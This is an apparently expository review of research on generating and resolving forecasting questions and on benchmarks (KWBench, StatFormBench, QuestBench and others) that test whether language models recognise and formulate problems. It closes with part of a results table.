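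Rewording changed the novelty scores of about 60% of the questions, but gains and losses were about equally common, so the averages make it look as though the wording hardly mattered. A gain in novelty can also have nothing to do with the expert's concern. The suggestion about Carlsmith's definition rose from 0.8 to 1, apparently because no other question relied on what Carlsmith would say. The ratings come from one person, who had also helped write the questions. Asking the experts how much of their concern the final wording covered would have been a better test of what the writers lost.

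### Agents that write and settle questions

Writing questions by hand is slow. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built by the company FutureSearch, that writes them with AI agents, meaning language models that can search the web. The system started from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. One agent reads each text, does some research and proposes up to seven rough questions. A second agent rewrites each question with definitions, dates and a source.

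Bosse and colleagues require the second agent to define every important term and give a start date and an end date. The agent can rely only on sources that are certain to exist at the deadline, which excludes a one-off report that a consultancy might not publish. A person should be able to find the answer in about ten minutes.

Other agents then check whether the question is hard enough to be worth researching, whether it is unambiguous, and whether an agent could settle it. A question needs the top rating on all three. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 of 14,073 questions remained, about one in nine. The lockout question would almost certainly have failed because it listed five alternative events, named no source, and left "responsible" undefined.

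The system wrote the questions around the start of October 2025, all due to resolve between 15 October and the end of the year. In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 settled the 131 questions on which they disagreed.

An expert forecaster then settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average. Three had no valid answer, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. The system had given the wrong answer to two questions and had answered two others that it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate from these counts that about 96% of the questions are verifiable and unambiguous and that the system settles about 95% correctly.

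About 4% of the system's questions were bad, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. That is encouraging, but three failures in a hundred are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 8%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus.

The system has most trouble when the answer is "no" and the event is obscure. If the United States had attacked Greenland, everyone would have heard, so the absence of news shows that it didn't. The absence of news doesn't show whether the US Treasury added at least five people or entities connected with Venezuela to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got that question wrong because few newspapers report sanctions listings and the agents would have had to search the Treasury's own database.

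### Difficulty and subquestions

To test whether better forecasters would do better on their questions, Bosse and colleagues had several models forecast all 1,499. Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.134, and the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst, 0.179. Always forecasting 29%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", would have scored about 0.21. Newer and larger models generally did better, so the questions seem to measure some kind of skill.

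For 500 of the questions, they also had an agent write three to five smaller questions, chosen to be informative about the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast the smaller questions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

Bosse and colleagues call this improvement significant, but the smaller questions helped in 94.4% of their random resamplings of the questions, just short of the usual standard. The agents researched the smaller questions two days after the main ones, so some of the gain may have come from fresher news or from more research.

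The Brier score can be split into calibration error and refinement, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. With the smaller questions, calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, which accounts for the whole improvement in the score. Refinement, where higher is better, fell slightly from 0.091 to 0.083. The smaller questions seem to have made the model's confidence more sensible without helping it tell which events were coming. One would expect good cruxes to do both, although differences this small could be chance.

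These tests cover whether questions are valid and difficult, but not whether they were worth asking. Bosse and colleagues want consequential questions, and they point out that theirs deal with serious subjects such as courts, trade and wars. But they treat interest and relevance to decisions as secondary, because both depend on who will use the forecast. That is reasonable for a test of forecasters, but it means the set includes a question about whether the tennis player Coco Gauff would win an award, and one about whether battery-electric cars would make up at least 6.5% of new registrations in Italy in November.

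In a survey, outside forecasters sorted 149 of the questions, which is the closest the paper comes to testing whether they were worth asking. The forecasters accepted about 75% and rejected 17% as trivial or uninteresting and 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

Aiming for difficulty can make a question less useful. Bosse and colleagues tell the second agent to change numerical thresholds so that the answer is as uncertain as possible, ideally with a probability between 30% and 70%. The clinic gets 40 calls an hour, and its three lines can handle at most 45. The manager needs to know whether calls will pass 45, even if that is unlikely. The agent might instead ask whether they will pass 41, which is harder to forecast but makes little difference to her.

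### Questions written after the event

Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions first and waited for the answers. To avoid the wait, other researchers have a language model use published news to write questions that somebody could have asked beforehand. They then test a forecaster that hasn't seen the news. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that such questions have faults that a forecaster can exploit.

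Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so questions drawn from them lean towards "yes". They are also far too specific. One question in a dataset that accompanied the paper *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2025) asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this without knowing that there was a body. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are of this kind.

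Writing questions from news articles can also leave out reasonable ones. If a company closes in early 2025, few articles will discuss its revenue later that year, so a model working from the news is unlikely to ask about it. Somebody could reasonably have asked in 2024, and the right answer would have been zero.

To see how much these patterns reveal about the answers, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to pick the answers without any news articles. They tested it on questions about later events than those it had trained on. On four-option questions from the same dataset, where guessing would get 25% right, it got up to 80%. On a new set of questions, generated with a newer model and better instructions, DeBERTa still got 55%. On yes-or-no questions that people had written, where guessing would get 50%, it got 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold.

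Some of this may be legitimate skill. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a big institution announces a plan, it almost never carries it out within three months. A small model that picks up this rule has learned something true about institutions. But the rule can hardly explain 80%, and a model that can answer that many questions without information about the world is doing little forecasting.

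Wrong answers in the records also weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose that 3% of the recorded answers are wrong, in either direction. An event with a 1% chance will then go down as a "yes" about 4% of the time (0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.039), so a forecaster can expect a better score by saying 4% than by saying 1%. Paleka and colleagues work through a version of this for the logarithmic scoring rule, assuming that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share η of the answers is wrong, someone who otherwise reports true probabilities gains most by never going closer to 0 or 1 than

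t = 2η / (1 + 2η).

With η at 3%, that means keeping every forecast between about 6% and 94%. An ambiguous question has a similar effect, because the forecaster has to allow for the chance that someone will read it the other way.

### Removing the clues

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 questions generated from news for training AI forecasters. The researchers tried to avoid yes-or-no questions, because a model can get half of them right with bad reasoning. One of their examples is who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. It comes with a sentence of background, an official source (an announcement by Ukraine's parliament), a date and a required form of answer (a full name).

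They took the news from fixed monthly archives, because search engines can include later information in results for past dates. One language model wrote up to three questions for each of 248,321 articles, 744,963 in total. A second model rejected about 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly settle the question, and picked the best remaining one from each article. It then rewrote any clues to the answer that it found in the title, background or resolution criteria. Finally, a program discarded any question that still contained the exact answer.

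The rewriting is necessary because the exact search catches only the answer itself. The answer to the example is Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister. A background paragraph saying that the economy minister was about to be promoted would have given it away without naming her.

When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on questions with the clues left in, it became worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for clues. When they removed only the clues, the model needed three times as much data and computing to perform as well as one trained on fully filtered questions.

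The example's wording still reveals that Ukraine would get a new prime minister by 17 July, whereas a forecaster in the spring would first have had to ask whether the prime minister would be replaced. This clue helps much less than it would in a yes-or-no question, because it doesn't reveal who got the job. But the question's writer chose the topic because of the later news.

### The pull towards what is easy to settle

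Everyone who writes forecasting questions is tempted to ask only what they can check. Chandak and colleagues accepted only short answers that were not numbers, usually names or places. This filter alone cut their set from 150,500 questions to 62,279. A forecaster trained on the remaining questions has practised predicting who will get a job, but not predicting quantities such as how many people will lose their jobs.

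Half of the 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues counted in ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, come from a single database of armed conflicts. All of them follow one of two templates, one of which is whether a country will have more of some kind of violent event in the next month than in an average month of the past year. The database makes such questions easy to write and settle, which justifies including some of them but not making them half of a test.

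Bosse and colleagues tell their agent that it sometimes works to replace the event in a question with one that is easier to define. Instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, the agent can ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. The new question would miss a naval blockade, or an invasion that begins with sabotage and paratroopers. The researchers tell the agent that faithfulness to the original question is desirable, but that they will judge its work first on the other criteria.

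The lockout question shows how far this could go. Suppose a financial regulator published the number of frozen bank accounts every March. An agent could ask whether next year's figure will exceed a million, and the question would probably pass every check. But it would no longer be about AI systems, voters, travellers or harm, and an ordinary wave of fraud could make the answer "yes".

One remedy is to combine several imperfect signs. McCaslin and colleagues join conditions with "or" when each sign alone would miss too many of the cases they care about, and with "and" when each alone is too weak. Ten of their 25 alignment questions combined different themes, usually with "and", in ways they had not found in any existing question. Combined questions are longer and take forecasters more effort. A writer could also split the lockout question into five, so that each is easier to settle and forecasters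 can say which kind of lockout worries them.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their forecasters again once the 2030 questions have resolved, to see whether they change their estimates as they predicted. The same survey could test the wording by also asking the expert who feared the lockout whether what they feared had happened. If the expert said yes but the question had officially resolved "no", that would show that the writers had settled a different question.

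## Recognising what kind of problem a situation poses

People often have to recognise the problem in a situation before they can choose a question or a method. A manager, for example, may have to judge what is going on from a few emails, a contract and a spreadsheet. In other cases, someone has already recognised the problem. When an expert fears that AI systems will lock people out of their bank accounts, the question writers only have to word it as a question.

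### Two readings of an offer

Suppose a company's owner receives an offer to buy it. She has 48 hours to accept, and after that she may not talk to other buyers for 60 days. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a paper describing a benchmark of professional tasks, reports that language models treat an offer like this as a valuation exercise. They estimate the company's future earnings, discount the later ones because money now is worth more than money later, and compare the total with the price.

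If the discounted earnings come to $40 million and the offer is $44 million, this method favours selling. An experienced dealmaker would also treat the terms as evidence about the buyer. A buyer who doesn't mean to overpay must think the company is worth at least $44 million to him. The deadline stops the owner from finding out what other buyers would pay, and the 60 days take away her bargaining power. Such terms are most useful to a buyer who thinks he is getting the company cheap.

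The owner can put rough numbers on this. Suppose she first thinks the company is equally likely to be worth $46 million or $60 million to the buyer. She guesses that a buyer who values it at $60 million would set terms like these eight times in ten, and a buyer who values it at $46 million would do so three times in ten. Having seen the terms, she should put the probability of the higher figure at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 73%. Asking for more money, or more time, now looks sensible. The discounted earnings still give her the lowest price she should accept, but they don't show how much more the buyer would pay.

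Her inference depends on how buyers usually behave, which the documents may not show. If every buyer in her trade sets a 48-hour deadline, she can infer nothing from this one. A buyer whose own share price is falling may have other reasons to hurry.

### A test that doesn't name the problem

KWBench (Knowledge Work Bench) contains 223 tasks. Maloo based 185 on real professional incidents and adapted the other 38 from existing benchmarks. Most tasks come with files such as memos, accounts and meeting notes. The model has to produce what a professional would, such as an assessment for a committee, and the prompt contains no hint about the kind of problem. Every model can run code, so arithmetic errors are unlikely to explain wrong answers.

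KWBench includes all the necessary facts, unlike tests with missing premises, but Maloo tried to make the important ones inconspicuous. He removed comments that gave the answer away, such as a note calling a contract's terms "Surprisingly loose", and reworded lines whose phrasing made them stand out.

He describes six recurring patterns from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people do.

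| Pattern | A case in KWBench | What the expert notices |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | A job candidate asks the company to match a rival offer of $210,000 | Nobody can check the claim, and the figure is above the market range |
| Conflicts of interest | The company's lawyers recommend an $80,000 audit before a launch | Nobody blames lawyers for caution, and these lawyers offered a waiver as an alternative |
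| Badly designed incentives | Sales staff keep writing "N/A" on a handover form after three attempts at reform | Careful entries cost them time and earn them nothing |
| Alliances | Two investors propose different directors for an empty board seat | The new director will hold the deciding vote |
| Interdependence | A football league schedules the last match of a team that is certain to go down | The result can change which other team survives |
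| Omissions | A sales team celebrates an $85,000 deal with six keen contacts | None of the six works in purchasing, law, security or finance |

Each task normally has 15 yes-or-no criteria, five of them mandatory. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero, a rule Maloo calls the mandatory gate. An answer that passes the gate scores

0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i,

where g and i are the shares of the "good-to-have" and "ideal" criteria that it meets. An answer that meets every mandatory criterion, four of the five good-to-have ones and two of the five ideal ones scores 0.78. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges each criterion separately.

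The mandatory criteria mostly describe mistakes to avoid. Before testing any model, Maloo wrote down how he expected models to go wrong on each task, and the criteria check for those errors. In the job candidate case, for example, an answer fails if it recommends going straight to the company's maximum of $195,000, because that reveals the maximum.

Maloo ran 16 models from ten organisations three times each and reported each model's best run. The table shows the top six.

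| Model | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Average score on tasks it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 219 | 27.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 of 223 | 21.1% | 84.1% |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 45 of 221 | 20.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 of 223 | 15.7% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 33 of 222 | 14.9% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 of 223 | 14.3% | 78.7% |

None of the 16 models passed 107 of the tasks.

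### Polished work on the wrong problem

The models' failed answers are often good in other ways. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on 158 tasks but still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria on them. On the tasks it passed, it met roughly 70%, judging by its average score. So the quality of the rest of an answer, such as its arithmetic and layout, is a poor guide to whether it addresses the right problem.

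In one task, a manager must draft the goals of a performance improvement plan, a formal document for an employee whose job is at risk. The employee is a skilled engineer, but three colleagues have left his team and blamed him. Only he understands three critical systems, which he has barely documented. He once sued a former employer for wrongful termination and recently said that his last company "tried to push me out too".

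On the expert reading, this man is preparing a legal case, and a court will examine the plan. Every goal should therefore depend on him alone and have a yes-or-no test. Taking part constructively in code reviews is a bad goal because he can claim that his colleagues refused to cooperate. The plan should require him to document his systems, but it should not rely on reviews by his peers, because he can call his peers biased. All 16 models wrote an ordinary plan for helping an employee improve, and all scored zero.

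Maloo calls the most common failure the cooperative default, meaning that models answer as though nobody in the situation has a reason to mislead anyone. In another task, a company pays its developers for finding bugs, and the number of bugs found rises by 316%. Every model praised the result, and none mentioned that the developers who wrote the code had found 67% of the bugs themselves, which suggests that they were planting bugs to collect the money.

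Maloo suggests several causes. People who rate answers during training may prefer agreeable ones, most professional writing is cooperative in tone, and a model trained to follow instructions may be less likely to question a request. These are all plausible, but he hasn't tested them.

Suspicion can also be a mistake, since a manager who assumes every candidate is bluffing will lose some good ones. KWBench contains some straightforward tasks, including a writing exercise with a fixed procedure, but a better test of recognition would pair each case with a nearly identical one in which the ordinary reading is correct. A model that had merely learned to distrust everyone would do well on the original cases but badly on their counterparts.

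### How much depends on the gate

The pass rates depend heavily on the rule that an answer scores zero if it misses one mandatory criterion. A model that met each of five mandatory criteria 77.5% of the time, independently, would pass about 28% of the tasks (0.775⁵ ≈ 0.28). Errors by the judge compound in the same way, so a judge that wrongly rejected 5% of satisfied criteria would fail nearly a quarter of perfect answers.

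According to KWBench's results page, *Models Solve Different Tasks*, Claude Opus 4.6 missed exactly one mandatory criterion on 55 tasks and GPT-5.4 did so on 77. If models could miss one and still pass, their pass rates would be about 53% and 56%, putting GPT-5.4 ahead. Maloo reasonably defends the stricter rule on the grounds that a single bad clause can ruin a legal document. But a model can recognise the situation and still fail, because one mandatory criterion in every task only checks for facts that appear in the files, and others require a particular remedy.

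Maloo also tried Claude Opus as the judge and found it too harsh. The scores therefore depend on which model is the judge, and the one he chose is also one of the 16 contestants.

The tasks also differ in how much they test recognition. Maloo places 85 of them in categories based on game theory, 33 under judgment under pressure, and 105 under what he calls domain execution, such as financial analysis and research planning. The share of tasks passed by at least one of the top eight models was 64% for judgment and between 50% and 75% in the execution categories. It was lower in the game-theory categories, ranging from 39% for conflicts of interest to 0% for badly designed incentives. This pattern supports Maloo's view that models have trouble with hidden motives. It also means that the headline figure of 27.9% mixes recognition with ordinary professional skill.

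Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both passed 26 tasks, which is only 31.7% of the 82 that at least one of them passed. KWBench's results page presents this as evidence that the models have different strengths, and argues that noise would have made the two sets overlap more. But noise makes them overlap less. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks and no chance on the rest. In two runs it would pass about 50 tasks each time, with about 25 in common, so the overlap would be 25 out of 75, or 33%. Comparing a model with itself could therefore produce about the figure that Maloo found. He ran each model three times and reports that the total usually moved by one to three percentage points, but the total doesn't show whether a model passed the same tasks each time.

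### Whose reading is the right one?

Maloo, of Clio AI, is the paper's only author. Practitioners reviewed his scenarios and the reasoning behind them, three language models drafted the criteria, and he chose among the drafts. Each task still has only one expert interpretation of the situation, and an answer that frames it differently will probably score zero.

That is fair for the football match, where anyone can check the tie-break rules, but less fair for a company that has six months of money left and 42 of whose 50 employees have signed a petition for a 40% pay cut instead of layoffs. Both options save the same amount. The mandatory criteria require the answer to choose layoffs, on the grounds that the best people would leave after a pay cut and the rest would stay. That reasoning may well be right, but the company has got through a crisis with pay cuts before, and a capable chief executive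 could choose them again knowing the risk.

The engineer's case has a similar weakness. According to the expert notes, the plan is meant to make his shortcomings legally undeniable, not to fix him. A manager who thinks the engineer deserves a real chance to improve has framed the situation differently, in a way that isn't obviously worse. One optional criterion rewards answers that state the plan's legal purpose openly, but a written statement of it would help the engineer's lawyers if the case reached court.

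Maloo acknowledges that KWBench has no human baseline. If experienced managers passed 90% of the tasks, the models' scores would look very poor. If two experienced managers often disagreed about what was going on in a task, many of the zeros would only show that a model disagreed with Maloo's experts.

The tested models date from early 2026, and nobody seems to have published KWBench scores for stronger models released since, so 27.9% is probably no longer the best a model can do. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a news item on a DeepLearning.AI site, reports that this newer model leads two other knowledge-work benchmarks. Those results are encouraging, but they come from different tasks and don't show whether the model would ask why a buyer is in a hurry.

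### Knowing a concept and using it

Maloo's most interesting claim is that the models already have the relevant concepts. When asked directly, they can explain how an adviser's interests may differ from a client's, or why a claim that takes no effort or risk to make is weak evidence, but they don't apply these ideas when given an actual lawyer's memo. If Maloo is right, the models need a prompt to use these concepts more than they need further knowledge.

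He gives no figures for this claim. A direct test, which he lists as future work, would rerun the same tasks with a hint such as "consider what the other party wants". If the hint restored the pass rate, the models had failed to recognise the problem. If it didn't, they may be unable to work through this kind of situation even after someone has identified it.

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) studied 192,000 reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer, from 18 models. They compared these with 1,346 records of people thinking aloud about 30 problems that the models also tackled. They labelled each trace with the mental operations it contained, from a list of 28 that includes setting goals, breaking a task into parts and checking a step.

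The models used nearly all of the operations that people used, but at different points. Most often they began building a solution before they had worked out the problem's relevant features and constraints. In successful traces from both people and models, this step came first. People also tended to work in that order on diagnoses and case studies.

An early attempt at a solution isn't always a mistake. The architecture teacher who drew a geometry onto a slope also started with a solution, then changed her aims after seeing the result. Li and colleagues found that models monitored themselves less than people did on ill-structured problems. They also found that people's wrong answers tended to become incoherent along the way, while the models' stayed coherent. This coherence fits with the polished failures on KWBench, and it makes a model's mistake harder to notice from its working.

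Li and colleagues then gave models an outline of the steps found in successful traces. For a dilemma, the steps were to identify the competing positions, think of possible resolutions, and trace what would follow from each. With these outlines, the strongest models' accuracy rose by 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems and by 18.8 on dilemmas alone, while weaker models got worse.

So the strongest models had some ability they weren't using, which supports Maloo's claim, at least for models of that quality. But an outline for dilemmas also reveals that the problem is a dilemma, so part of the gain may come from having somebody else recognise the type of problem. Dilemmas have no answer key, so an improvement in accuracy depends on who or what grades the answers. The outline resembles the grader's idea of a good answer if both include a list of the competing positions.

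### Naming the statistical problem

In Kimball's case of the corrosion engineer, the consultant mistook a set of percentages for a sample and recommended the wrong method. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Models for Statistical Problem Formulation*, tested language models on identifying the kind of problem. They point out that most existing tests specify the analysis in advance, whereas people usually start with an informal goal and a lot of data.

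Recognising a statistical problem can be divided into two parts. A model first has to name the kind of problem, then pick the relevant variables and give each one its role. Suppose a clinic's manager asks whether text messages have helped, and her spreadsheet lists every patient's calls before and after the messages began, along with their age, their doctor and how long they waited. The analyst has to see that this compares the same people at two times, which calls for a different method from comparing two separate groups. He also has to choose the number of calls as the outcome and leave out the waiting times, unless the manager cares about those too.

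The benchmark, StatFormBench, has 1,013 samples from five statistics textbooks and a library of data science cases, covering 20 broad kinds of problem and 85 narrower ones. Wang and colleagues tested 14 models. Without worked examples in the prompt, the best scores were 72.0 for naming the narrower kind of problem and 63.2 for the overlap between the variables a model chose and the correct ones. No model was consistently best at both, and more elaborate prompts helped little or unreliably.

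This is a cleaner test than KWBench because people are much less likely to disagree about whether a question calls for a comparison of paired measurements. Even with textbook examples, a model seems to name the problem wrongly more than a quarter of the time, although with 85 categories some errors may confuse similar categories that would lead to the same conclusion. Some of the shortfall in choosing variables may be harmless too, since a model that picked all three correct variables and one unnecessary one would score 75 on the usual measure of overlap.

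Textbook exercises are also easier than consulting because an author writes each one to illustrate a method and includes the facts that point to it. Kimball's engineer had left out how he got his nineteen numbers, and even a consultant skilled at sorting problems into 85 categories would have needed to ask him.

Elaborate prompts did little here, while Li and colleagues got gains from their outlines, but the tasks differ. An outline can lead a model to look for competing positions, but it can't help much if the model can't identify which of 85 labels fits.

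### Mathematics inside a story

A wrong answer on KWBench doesn't show whether the model misread the situation or reasoned badly afterwards. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these two errors by putting mathematics problems with known answers into stories. The problems come from MATH-500, a standard set, and from two years of the AIME, a competition for American high-school students.

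One original problem asks for the last three digits of the number of ordered triples of positive integers, none larger than 3⁶, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. The first rewritten version presents the integers as the outputs of three components in an energy system, none above 729, and requires the sum of their cubes to be divisible by 2,187. The mathematics is identical, and the rewritten version still gives all the numbers needed.

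The second version leaves out some of the numbers. Three drones each take a whole number of steps below some power of 3, and in the story, 250 steps are allowed and 2,000 are not. The only power of 3 that fits is 729. The solver must work out the other missing number the same way, from one total that fails a test and one that passes.

Cao and colleagues tested 61 models, 46 of them open-source. Accuracy fell by an average of 13 percentage points on the plain stories, for both open-source and proprietary models. When the stories also hid some conditions, it fell by 20 points for proprietary models and 34 for open-source ones. GPT-5, the best of the 61, solved 27 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME in their original form, 24 as plain stories and 20 with hidden conditions.

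The researchers also checked whether each model had identified the right mathematical problem in the story. GPT-5 did so 81.4% of the time, and when it did, it reached the right answer 82.7% of the time. Taken together, the models made most of their errors in formulating the problem.

Some of these errors may come from the wording of the stories. Experts checked that every story was equivalent to its original, but in the drone example the number of steps must stay "below" the threshold, while the original allows 3⁶ itself. A solver who took "below" literally would exclude 729 and get 422 instead of the original answer, 735. Cao and colleagues would mark 422 wrong, although it correctly answers the question as written. If there are many such slips, the drop in accuracy partly measures how well a model guesses what the writers meant.

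Models did better after training on whole problems in story form, but they still did worse on these than on the originals. Training a separate model just to turn stories into mathematics didn't help. This suggests that formulation may be hard to learn apart from solving, roughly as the designers who doubted the separation would expect. But the failure of one training method is only weak evidence that others would fail.

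These stories also leave the solver little to decide, because each contains one mathematical problem and everything needed to solve it. The owner with the 48-hour offer has no guarantee that her documents contain only one problem, or that anyone has checked whether it has an answer.

### The same task in other words

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people can find one version of a puzzle much harder than another with the same structure. If a story makes a problem harder, rewording might make it easier. *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording with eight language models on 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming.

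They rewrote problems in three ways. One spelled out the smaller goals within a problem, another recast it as a different kind of task, such as checking a claim, and the third removed surface detail. Each rewrite had to keep the same meaning, constraints and correct answer, and was produced without access to that answer. The models then solved every version with the same instructions.

The models averaged 56.0% on the original wording and 83.6% when someone who knew the answers picked the best version of each problem, whether original or rewritten. The increase does not show how much wording matters, because picking the right answer from several raises the score even if the rewriting achieves nothing. For example, on a question whose only options are "valid" and "invalid", a model that guessed at random on six versions would be right at least once 98% of the time.

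Zhang and colleagues checked for this with one model, GPT-4o-mini.

| What GPT-4o-mini could use | Problems with at least one right answer |
|---|---|
| Original wording, one attempt | 43.7% |
| Original wording, six attempts | 54.8% |
| Original wording and five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| Original wording and the planned rewrites | 76.0% |

Free paraphrases produced about half of the gain, so at most half comes from the particular kinds of rewriting. The rewrites that spell out smaller goals give a fairer figure, because each problem had only one of them, so nobody could pick the best afterwards. They raised the average from 56.0% to 60.5%. Much of that increase came from GPT-4o-mini, and the other seven models gained about 2.4 points on average.

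The effect also depended on the problem. Spelling out the smaller goals helped when the task was to choose among options, but recasting such problems as a different kind of task lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. In one programming problem, the model was told to add items to a list, and it wrote a program that changed the list in the wrong way. It solved the problem when this was reworded as a question about what the list should look like afterwards. But when a similar rewrite turned a question about how an ordinary person would judge a cause into a policy evaluation, the model missed the important detail.

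Anyone rewriting a problem therefore has to recognise its type first. Zhang and colleagues used their results to make a rule for choosing which rewrite to apply, if any, and tested it on another 1,064 problems. The rule led to rewrites of 18.7% of the problems, and accuracy on those rose by 11.0 points. Accuracy over the whole set rose from 61.7% to 63.8%. When a language model chose rewrites without the earlier results, accuracy on the problems it rewrote fell by 5.6 points.

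The two-point gain is modest, and all of it comes from making a given problem easier to solve. Every permitted rewrite has to keep the correct answer, so none could have helped the clinic's adviser. The answer to the question about phone lines would still have been five, however he restated it.

### A proposal for agents that find their own questions

In all these tests, someone else gives the system its task. *Autonomous Question Formation for Large Language Model–Driven AI Systems* (Su, 2026) proposes that an AI agent should decide for itself which question needs an answer before it chooses a task. The questions would come from the agent's condition, its surroundings, and its dealings with other agents. An agent might ask about anything that has changed suddenly or moved outside its normal range, and it would record which questions led to good results so that it could ask better ones later.

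Su tested part of this in a simulation of five agents, called monkeys, that share a field of 60 vegetables for 20 days. Each monkey needs three vegetables a day. A vegetable grows back in four days if the monkey that ate it waters the spot, and in eight days if not. With watering, the field can supply exactly the 15 vegetables a day that the monkeys need, and without it only about half as many. Each monkey also has an even chance of being unhappy on any day, and a monkey that fails to greet an unhappy one won't water its vegetable.

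Su compared three versions. In the first, the monkeys eat when hungry and never water anything. In the second, a language model receives the number of vegetables left and decides whether to water. In the third, it also receives the other monkeys' moods and can have its monkey greet them. Missed meals fell significantly from the first version to the second, and by more than 60% from the second to the third.

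The result is easy to believe, but it is little evidence about forming questions. Su wrote the rule that makes moods matter and then gave the information about moods to only one version. The language model in that version did not have to raise the question of whether the other monkeys' feelings affected the harvest, because the prompt had already mentioned them. An experimenter could test the proposal by letting every version look up anything about the field and the other monkeys, and seeing which ones asked about moods.

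The paper also contains what Su calls a proof that such an agent can avoid harm and keep itself going. The argument depends mostly on the assumptions that dangers show up as sudden changes or abnormal readings, that the agent can observe them, and that a language model will then suggest a suitable response. These assumptions hold for smoke or a failing battery, but the clinic's needless calls would not have set off any alarm. Six in ten callers were ringing about their test results, and if this had gone on for years, the readings would have looked normal.

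## Noticing that a question is incomplete or badly posed

Nothing in the clinic manager's question about phone lines looked wrong, but other questions have faults that a careful reader can spot from the wording or by trying to answer them. The table shows four kinds of fault, with an example and a sensible reply for each.

| Fault | Example | Sensible reply |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | My living room is 6 metres long. How many 60 cm tiles do I need? | Ask how wide the room is |
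| A false premise | Write a program that draws a triangle with sides 1, 4 and 8 | Explain that no such triangle exists |
| An ambiguity | Which is the clinic's busiest day? (Calls peak on Monday, visits on Thursday) | Give both answers, or ask which is meant |
| A sound question that doesn't serve the asker's purpose | How many phone lines would cut the wait? | Answer, and suggest finding out why people ring |

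The tile example comes from *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), and the triangle example from *BSBench* (Erziev, 2025). The triangle is impossible because any two sides must add up to more than the third.

The best reply depends on who can fix the question. If a homeowner leaves out the width of his room, only he can supply it, but anyone who knows some geometry can correct a mistake in a question about a triangle. When a question is ambiguous, answering both readings is often quicker than asking which was meant, but asking is better if each answer would take a week's work. When a sound question doesn't serve the asker's purpose, she may still want the answer, so a good adviser gives it and adds the question that would serve her better.

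Some incomplete questions can still be answered. A homeowner who asks how many tiles he needs without giving the width can be told "ten tiles for every 60 centimetres of width" and work out the total himself. A question with a false premise can sometimes be answered too. Someone who asks how long a cold lasts if he takes antibiotics can be told that antibiotics don't work on colds and that he will probably feel better within a week or so.

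### Deleting one fact

Testing whether someone asks good questions is difficult because there are usually several good ones. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and MIT, solves this by deleting one necessary fact from each complete problem. The right question is then the one that recovers enough information to solve the problem.

QuestBench treats a problem as a set of variables, the rules connecting them, the known values, and a target variable. A problem is underspecified if the rules and known values don't determine the target. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. If x₀ is the number she started with and x₁ the number she ate, the target is y = x₀ − x₁, and the only known value is x₁ = 1. A language model must choose between asking for x₀, asking for x₁, and saying that it needs no question,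 and the correct choice is to ask for x₀.

The logic problems concern an imaginary person called Alice. Suppose that anyone jittery and strange is stubborn, and that anyone stubborn and smart is strange. Alice is jittery and smart. Is she stubborn? The right question to ask is whether she is strange. If she is, she is stubborn by the first rule. If she isn't, she can't be stubborn, because a stubborn and smart person would be strange. The real problems average 38 properties and 48 rules, which makes them much harder to search.

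In the planning problems, the model has to find the shortest series of moves that puts stacks of blocks into a given arrangement, but it has only partial information about how the blocks start out. Sometimes the missing information makes no difference, and the correct choice is to ask nothing. Other problems are school mathematics, presented both as equations and in words.

Li, Kim and Wang tested models between June 2024 and March 2025. The table shows how often some of them picked a right question when given no worked examples and no instruction to reason step by step. The table also includes a simple program that searches outwards through the rules, up to a fixed number of steps.

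| | Logic | Planning | School maths (equations) | School maths (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
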